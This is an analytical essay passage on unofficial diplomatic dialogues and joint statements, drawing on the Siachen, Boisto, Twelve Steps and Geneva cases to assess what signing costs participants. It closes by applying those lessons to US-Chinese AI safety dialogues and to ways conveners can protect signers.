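Some experienced practitioners think avoiding a text does more harm than writing one. Rouhana argued that workshops without clear expected outcomes would leave the field in "double marginality", ignored by policymakers and unable to establish itself as an academic subject. An outcome doesn't have to be a document, but a document is the easiest outcome to show people.

Shortly before the Camp David summit of 2000, the political scientist Shibley Telhami made a more direct case for drafting in *Freeing the Process for Mideast Peace Talks*. He wrote that official negotiators lacked serious reference points and could not risk showing good will. He wanted unofficial Israeli and Palestinian experts to write non-binding proposals to guide the negotiators. By this argument, experts should write because they have less to lose than negotiators. Telhami later ran a group with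 Kelman that was moving towards a joint paper of its own in 2005.

Writing also exposes agreement that exists only because nobody has defined the words. Every member of the Israeli-Palestinian group supported a "two-state solution", but Ma'oz and colleagues saw that people meant very different things by it. They therefore wrote that the Palestinian state must not be fragmented, must be free of occupying troops and must control its own land and resources. Someone who had used the phrase to mean limited self-rule would have had to object. The paper also says that allowing settlements to expand damages the future relationship. One of the Israelis who signed it, Yossi Katz, was a member of parliament, and in a friendly conversation he might never have had to decide whether he accepted that claim.

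A text also gives the next meeting a starting point. The refugee paper listed a few unsettled questions, including how many people could return and how much compensation Israel would pay. Alpher and Shikaki hoped the paper would help frame the issue for productive negotiation. Participants in the Inter-Tajik Dialogue used their memoranda in much the same way, without publishing them widely.

Other practitioners value publication itself. An Israeli-Palestinian dialogue group issued the *Framework for a Public Peace Process* (1991) and invited people to sign it, to prove publicly that the two sides could agree on concrete issues. In 2003 the former Israeli justice minister Yossi Beilin and a team of Palestinians were drafting what became the Geneva Initiative. The Forward's *Palestinians, Israelis To Release Joint Peace Initiatives* reported that this and similar unofficial plans described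 a final agreement in more detail than the official American-backed "road map".

Even so, the Geneva text never uses the phrase "right of return", and its supporters described the refugee terms differently to Israelis and to Palestinians. Drafting had forced them to be precise about much else, but it hadn't settled the question both audiences cared about most.

The shared glossary that Guest and colleagues recommend would bring some of these benefits with less pressure, since participants could learn where they define terms differently without having to defend a policy at home.

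### Texts that anyone could sign

The case for drafting depends on people confronting a disagreement once they see it on the page. But if everybody has to sign by Thursday, making the sentence more general is easier. As in the earlier example with five participants, unanimity limits the text to what the most reluctant person will accept, and a deadline leaves little time to change that person's mind.

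The result may be a sentence that experts can sign whatever their position. Suppose half of a group of experts favour compulsory safety tests for AI systems and half oppose them. All of them would sign a statement that AI "should be developed responsibly", so the chance that a signer favours the tests is still 50%. If the statement instead calls for compulsory tests, and 80% of the supporters but only 10% of the opponents sign it, that chance rises to 89%.

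A vague sentence is less likely to harden positions because it is easy to reinterpret later. A convener who removes every risky phrase will therefore have a calmer meeting, but will learn less from it.

A group can write a strong text under a tight deadline. The Beijing group agreed on its five red lines in a day, and several of them are specific enough for a reader to disagree with. Advance preparation may explain this, or the organizers may have invited people who already shared a view and could therefore agree on specifics quickly. When a more divided group runs out of time, it can print both versions of the disputed sentence and say which participants support each.

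## When does a statement put its signers at risk?

When a statement shows who supports which version of a sentence, readers learn more, but critics can also see whom to attack. In the cases below, governments mostly just disowned the text, and it was usually the signers' own compatriots who attacked them.

### The Siachen proposal, 2012

Indian and Pakistani troops have faced each other around the Siachen glacier, in the disputed region of Kashmir, since 1984. India holds the higher ground. From November 2011 the University of Ottawa and the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, brought together retired officers, diplomats and officials from both countries. USIP and a centre at the US National Defense University supported the project, with help from Stanford University, according to the conveners' press release, Atlantic Council (2012).

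The group's account, the Atlantic Council's *India-Pakistan Military CBMs project Phase 1 Final Report* (2012), doesn't identify a drafter. It records that members discussed and adopted the report in Lahore in September 2012 and agreed to publish it, and that the two co-chairs would give it to their governments.

The Atlantic Council's *Siachen Proposal* (2012) called for both armies to withdraw in a package of linked steps. They would jointly record their present positions, and pairs of Indian and Pakistani helicopters would check that the posts were empty. In an article that the Atlantic Council republished, Vice Admiral A.K. Singh, an Indian participant, explained why the steps were linked. India's official position was that Pakistan must first authenticate the positions, but the Pakistanis feared that India would then end the talks.

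Critics treated the text as a signed agreement, although nobody had signed anything, because the report lists all 21 participants with their former ranks and the press release announced a consensus. *Track II finds a path to Siachen solution* (Bhattacharya, 2012) reported the news in India on 1 October. The conveners' release followed a day later and gave the co-chairs' personal email addresses.

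A month later, Katoch, a retired Indian general, questioned the Indian co-chair, Air Chief Marshal Shashi Tyagi. According to Indian Defence Review's *Discussion on Siachen De-militarization with Air Chief Marshal Tyagi, Co-chair Track-II* (2012), Tyagi replied that the organisers had chosen each member, that everyone had acted as an individual, and that the document only recorded what they had discussed. Katoch, who had already called the group's actions treason, told Tyagi he was now more convinced that they were.

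Tyagi was right that nobody had signed, but "an account" is too weak a term for a proposal the group had adopted by consensus. Singh defended himself better by writing that the group had worked out how to demilitarise the glacier and left the government to decide why and when. He also listed reasons for India to stay. But the proposal doesn't make this distinction, and states that both sides "should agree to withdraw". Anyone who read only the proposal would have thought Singh wanted India to leave.

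The group's authority was also unclear. The foreign ministry and the armed forces had briefed the Indian members, and the military had told them it opposed demilitarisation. Afterwards the members sent their report to the defence minister and the service chiefs. Indian Defence Review asked whether the government was secretly behind the exercise and, if not, why officials had briefed private citizens. Most members said they had no instructions, but the Review, a hostile source, reported that a few privately admitted having some. In November the defence minister said India's position hadn't changed.

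*Non-State Actors Who Bring Nations Closer* (The Hindu, 2013), a reply from the Ottawa side, complained that critics called Track II both a waste of time and a sinister plot. It also argued that the word "diplomacy" was a mistake, since participants don't represent a state. But when a military institute in Delhi offered to host a debate, the sponsors declined because it would be "disruptive" to change an established process. Indian Defence Review took the refusal as a sign that the sponsors had something to hide.

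There seems to be no report of any participant facing charges or losing a post. The dialogue met again in Bangkok in January 2013 with the same co-chairs, according to Harmala (2013), *India-Pakistan Track II Military-to-Military Dialogue Takes Place in Bangkok*. Neither government took up the proposal. Its critics also feared that Pakistan would quote the Indian officers' concession forever, much as critics of the Israeli-Palestinian refugee paper feared that a compromise would become the opening offer in the next negotiations.

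### The Boisto plan, 2014

In June 2014, while Ukraine was fighting Russian-backed forces in its east, six Americans and seven Russians, but no Ukrainians, met on the Finnish island of Boistö. Their 24-point plan appears in Friedman (2014), *Here's One American-Russian 24-Point Plan to Solve Ukraine*. Finland's foreign ministry, the Carnegie Corporation of New York and the Moscow research institute IMEMO supported the meeting. At least five of the 13 participants worked for Carnegie or IMEMO or sat on IMEMO's board. The participants called the plan "the fruit of that session" and didn't name a drafter.

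The Kharkiv Human Rights Protection Group reported that the Finnish ministry kept the talks quiet until late August. The Atlantic and the Russian newspaper Kommersant then published the plan on 26 August, the day the Ukrainian and Russian presidents met in Minsk.

The American version calls for the withdrawal of "regular Russian and Ukrainian army units", which implies that Russia's army was in Ukraine. Kommersant's version, *Toward a diplomatic resolution of the Ukraine crisis*, has only "regular army units". Moscow was denying that its army was there, and this wording meant the Russian signers didn't have to defend an admission at home. An editor in Washington may have added "Russian and Ukrainian" to help American readers, since the American version also spells out abbreviations. Either way, it isn't clear that all 13 people had approved both texts.

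Kommersant also printed a note that everyone had taken part as an individual, and that the affiliations didn't signify endorsement "by anyone other than those listed above". The note protected the participants' employers but not the participants, because it confirmed their endorsement.

About 90 American, European, Ukrainian and Russian experts and former officials soon replied in an open letter, the Democratic Initiatives Foundation's *A Ukraine Peace Plan That Excludes Ukrainians Is Unacceptable* (2014). They wrote that the plan didn't deserve serious consideration because it left out Ukrainians, and that it treated Russia and Ukraine as equals when Russia was the aggressor. The Boisto group had written that wider talks "must include" Ukrainians, but its list already covered Crimea, the Russian language and Ukraine's place outside military alliances before any Ukrainians had joined.

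Some of the Boisto plan's content was less provocative than its origin. The National Interest's *Facing Reality in Ukraine* points out that Ukraine's own president had already proposed an amnesty for combatants who hadn't committed war crimes. Even PONARS Eurasia's *What's Wrong with the Boisto Plan* finds some merit in the plan, but says it would freeze the conflict without resolving it.

No signer seems to have faced anything worse than criticism. The plan had little future, since it asked for respect for the non-aligned status "stipulated by Ukrainian legislation", which Ukraine's parliament repealed in December 2014.

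### The Twelve Steps, 2020

The next attempt did include Ukrainians, and they suffered the worst consequences. The Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group convened this attempt. Five former officials from Britain, Germany, Russia and the United States led the group with their organisations. One of them was Wolfgang Ischinger, the chairman of the Munich Security Conference. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Fact Sheet on "Twelve Steps Toward Greater Security in Ukraine"* credits the text to more than 25 participants working over six months.

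The Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group's *Twelve Steps* (2020) proposed mine clearance, a search for missing people and a closer link between sanctions and progress on the ceasefire agreements. The last step was a national dialogue about Ukrainian identity that would "engage with perspectives" from neighbours, including Russia. The three Ukrainian signers were the former diplomats Oleksandr Chalyi and Vasyl Filipchuk, and Oleksiy Semeniy, who had advised the secretary of Ukraine's security council until the month before.

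*The 12-Step Plan*, by the journalist Matsuka, describes how the statement came out. Kommersant published it first, on the morning of 14 February, the opening day of the Munich conference. It also appeared on the conference's website beside the official report, so it looked like the conference's own position. It disappeared from the site a few hours later but was back by the evening of the next day, under a heading about a "controversial debate" and alongside criticism of it.

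Three Ukrainians had signed the text, but Ukraine's foreign ministry called it a private initiative that didn't match the country's position, according to UNIAN's *MFA Ukraine comments on "Munich plan" for Donbas settlement*. President Volodymyr Zelensky complained on stage in Munich, with Ischinger present, that people kept trying to settle the war behind Ukraine's back. "You can ask us," he said.

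The Atlantic Council's *Flawed peace plan for Ukraine doesn't pass muster* (2020), signed by 29 former American officials and experts, appeared on the day the plan was released. Nine of them had also signed the letter against the Boisto plan, so the conveners could have guessed who would object. The critics thought most of the steps were constructive and objected mainly to the opening words, "the conflict in and around Ukraine". They suspected the drafters had chosen this phrase to persuade members of the Russian elite to sign. If so, the Ukrainian signers had to defend at home a phrase chosen to make signing easier for Russians. In the Atlantic Council's *How Kyiv views the 12 step plan* (2020), about 80 Ukrainian politicians, scholars and groups were more critical and saw no point in discussing the plan's substance.

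Some of the signers' private information then appeared on Myrotvorets, a Ukrainian website that lists people it regards as enemies of the country. The Atlantic Council, the critics' institution, condemned this in *Why we welcome debate on Ukraine* (2020) and singled out the treatment of the three Ukrainians. Three days later, the Council and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) jointly condemned threats of violence against signers of both the Twelve Steps and the reply.

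Americans on the list had a much easier time. Georgia Tech publicized its two signers in *Nunn and Breedlove Support Statement by the Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group (EASLG)*. William Burns, who also signed, became director of the CIA a year later. Of the Americans, Matthew Rojansky came closest to being harmed by signing. Axios reported in 2021 that the White House had decided against making him its Russia director after critics called him soft on Moscow. They objected to much of his work, so the statement can't have been the only reason.

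The conveners' replies to the critics were uneven. NTI said the steps were a menu of options, not a peace plan, and quoted the critics' praise for most of them. Ischinger told reporters that he had signed in a private capacity and that "all this should not be taken so terribly seriously", according to UNIAN's *Don't take it so seriously*. His remark is unlikely to have reassured the Ukrainians whose details were online. Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022 ended any chance the proposals had.

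### The Geneva Accord, 2003

The Israelis and Palestinians behind the Geneva Accord expected opposition and planned for it. Yossi Beilin and Yasser Abed Rabbo, former ministers who had negotiated for their governments until early 2001, convened the talks with Swiss support. Their two teams wrote the accord, a model treaty, and finished it in Jordan in October 2003. Those who endorsed it included several Palestinian politicians, a former Israeli military chief, and Amram Mitzna, who had led the Israeli Labor Party earlier that year.

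The Israeli press reported the story almost immediately. The organisers then mailed the text to households across Israel and held a public ceremony in Geneva on 1 December. Ariel Sharon's government condemned the initiative, and opponents on both sides called the signers traitors. Beilin answered that only governments could make peace, and that the text proved there was a Palestinian partner. Yasser Arafat sent a warm letter for the ceremony but did not endorse the terms.

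These signers were politicians with parties to defend them, which a physicist or a retired admiral does not have. The publicity didn't end their careers. Beilin became leader of a left-wing party a few months later, and Abed Rabbo stayed in the Palestinian leadership.

Neither government adopted the accord, but Sharon's adviser Dov Weissglas said in 2004 that its broad support was one of the pressures behind the plan to withdraw from Gaza without an agreement. The accord's signers had wanted a negotiated peace instead.

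### Pugwash and its patron

Cold War critics targeted funders as well as scientists. Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-born industrialist, paid for the first Pugwash conference in 1957 and held it in the village where he was born. He also praised Soviet leaders and attacked the FBI on television. In 1958 a congressional committee announced that it would summon him, though it never did. He accepted the Soviet Union's Lenin Peace Prize in 1960. The scientists who ran Pugwash worried that his opinions would discredit them, and found other funders.

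In 1960, a year before it published a critical study of the Pugwash conferences, a Senate subcommittee on internal security summoned the chemist Linus Pauling. He had signed the 1955 manifesto that led to the conferences and had since collected thousands of scientists' signatures against nuclear testing. The signers' names were already public, but the senators wanted the names of the people who had helped him collect the signatures. Pauling refused because he feared reprisals. Conveners who publish the names of signers may therefore still need to protect the names of the people who helped collect the signatures.

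The suspicion didn't harm everyone. Jerome Wiesner and Walt Rostow went to a Pugwash meeting in Moscow in late 1960 and were working in the White House within months. Their closeness to the incoming president probably protected them, and a junior scientist didn't have that protection.

### What could signing an AI statement cost?

In 2023 Guest and colleagues warned that participants in US-Chinese safety dialogues could damage their careers or credibility if outsiders thought they were dealing improperly with an adversary. Officials might also see a dialogue as an unauthorised attempt to influence foreign policy. After five IDAIS statements, there seems to be no public report of a signer losing a job, a grant or permission to travel for signing. This is only moderately reassuring, because a scientist who misses a promotion may never learn why, and lists of signers don't include people who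 were too afraid to sign.

Chinese scientists probably have the most to lose. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal secrets. Those who went anyway were told to report their plans beforehand and brief officials afterwards. The reported advice concerned travel rather than signing statements, and none of the five IDAIS meetings took place in the United States. But a scientist who depends on permission to attend future meetings has a reason to avoid endorsing wording that officials might dislike.

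Chinese law adds to the uncertainty. Since 2023 the counter-espionage law has covered documents and data "related to national security", which could include a good deal of AI research. Under a 2017 law, a foreign non-profit without a registered office in China needs a Chinese partner to hold even a temporary event, so the partner takes on some of the risk.

Employees of American AI companies have a different problem. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict access to their products in China and argue that the United States must protect its lead, while also calling for cooperation on safety. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for both in an essay in September 2026, China's foreign ministry accused him of "fearmongering". An employee who signed a joint text might face the opposite charge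 at home. Guest and colleagues add that employers who fear leaks of technical secrets may not let staff attend, and suggest rules against discussing technical specifics.

Congress has so far looked mainly at money and research ties. In January 2024 House committees asked about federal grants to Song-Chun Zhu, an AI researcher who had moved from Los Angeles to Beijing. That November Senator Ted Cruz asked the Justice Department whether the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British group, should have registered as a foreign agent. Heide worked there when he signed the Ditchley statement, but Cruz's complaint was about European influence on American AI rules, not IDAIS.

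The best-documented harm came from criminal investigations. Under the China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, federal prosecutors charged several academics with hiding Chinese connections. They arrested Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT, and dropped the case a year later. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 Chinese-American scientists and reported in 2023 that 72% didn't feel safe as academic researchers. These are the scientists a convener would most like to have, because they know both countries, though neither the prosecutions nor the survey concerned joint statements.

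The main risk for someone who advises an official is that people will think the official approved the text. American advisers also hear about the Logan Act of 1799, which forbids citizens without authority from dealing with a foreign government to influence it in a dispute with the United States. An American who presents red lines to officials in Beijing is trying to influence a foreign government, but a prosecutor would also have to identify a dispute between the two countries. The act has led to two indictments, the last in 1852, and no convictions. It is more useful for political attacks. Donald Trump accused John Kerry of breaking it by meeting Iran's foreign minister after leaving office, but prosecutors never charged Kerry.

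### What conveners can do

The Ukrainian cases suggest that conveners should worry first about who is missing. Inviting a few citizens of an absent country isn't enough, because their government can disown them and they have to go home afterwards. A convener can show the text to that government before publication, even if it will probably object. In AI dialogues, most of the world is absent. Guest and colleagues suggest inviting people from other countries so that a dialogue looks less like a contest between two powers. Inviting them would also make it look less like two powers deciding for everybody else.

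Delaying the release gives signers time to warn their employers and prepare answers. NTI's explanation that the Twelve Steps were a menu of options would have helped more on the morning of release than after critics had replied. But a finished text can leak, as the Siachen proposal may have done, so signers need those answers before the final draft circulates.

A note that signers speak in a personal capacity helps only if readers see it and it matches the rest of the page. The Boisto note was missing from the American version. The Twelve Steps listed Semeniy's recent government post next to his name, which made him look more official than he was. Conveners print such titles because they give a statement weight, but every title makes it less believable that the signer speaks only for himself or herself. Letting signers choose their own descriptions would at least leave the choice of title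 to the people who bear the risk.

Guest and colleagues suggest publishing only some of the participants' names. This works for people who attend a meeting but don't want to endorse its text publicly. It works less well in a small field, where colleagues who see eight names out of ten can often guess the other two.

A right to withdraw one's name protects a signer much less after publication than before it. UNIAN (2020) counted 46 signers of the Twelve Steps soon after its release. A version marked as updated on 19 February lists 45, without explaining the update. Ischinger had mentioned the former Swedish prime minister Carl Bildt as a fellow signer, but Bildt isn't on that list. Somebody may have withdrawn, or Ischinger and the reporters may have made mistakes, but either way the earlier lists were already in circulation.

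A convener could also collect conditional signatures. A Chinese scientist might agree to sign only if at least five others from China do, and the convener would keep all the names private until enough people had agreed. This could protect signers who would otherwise be easy to single out, as three Ukrainians were on a list of more than 40 people.

Once a statement's signers come under attack, the most useful help may come from its opponents. In the Atlantic Council's *Joint Statement from Nuclear Threat Initiative Co-Chair and CEO Ernest J. Moniz* (2020), the heads of the Council and the Nuclear Threat Initiative said that the threats "must stop now". The Atlantic Council did not like the Twelve Steps, so its objection to the threats could not be attributed to agreement with them.
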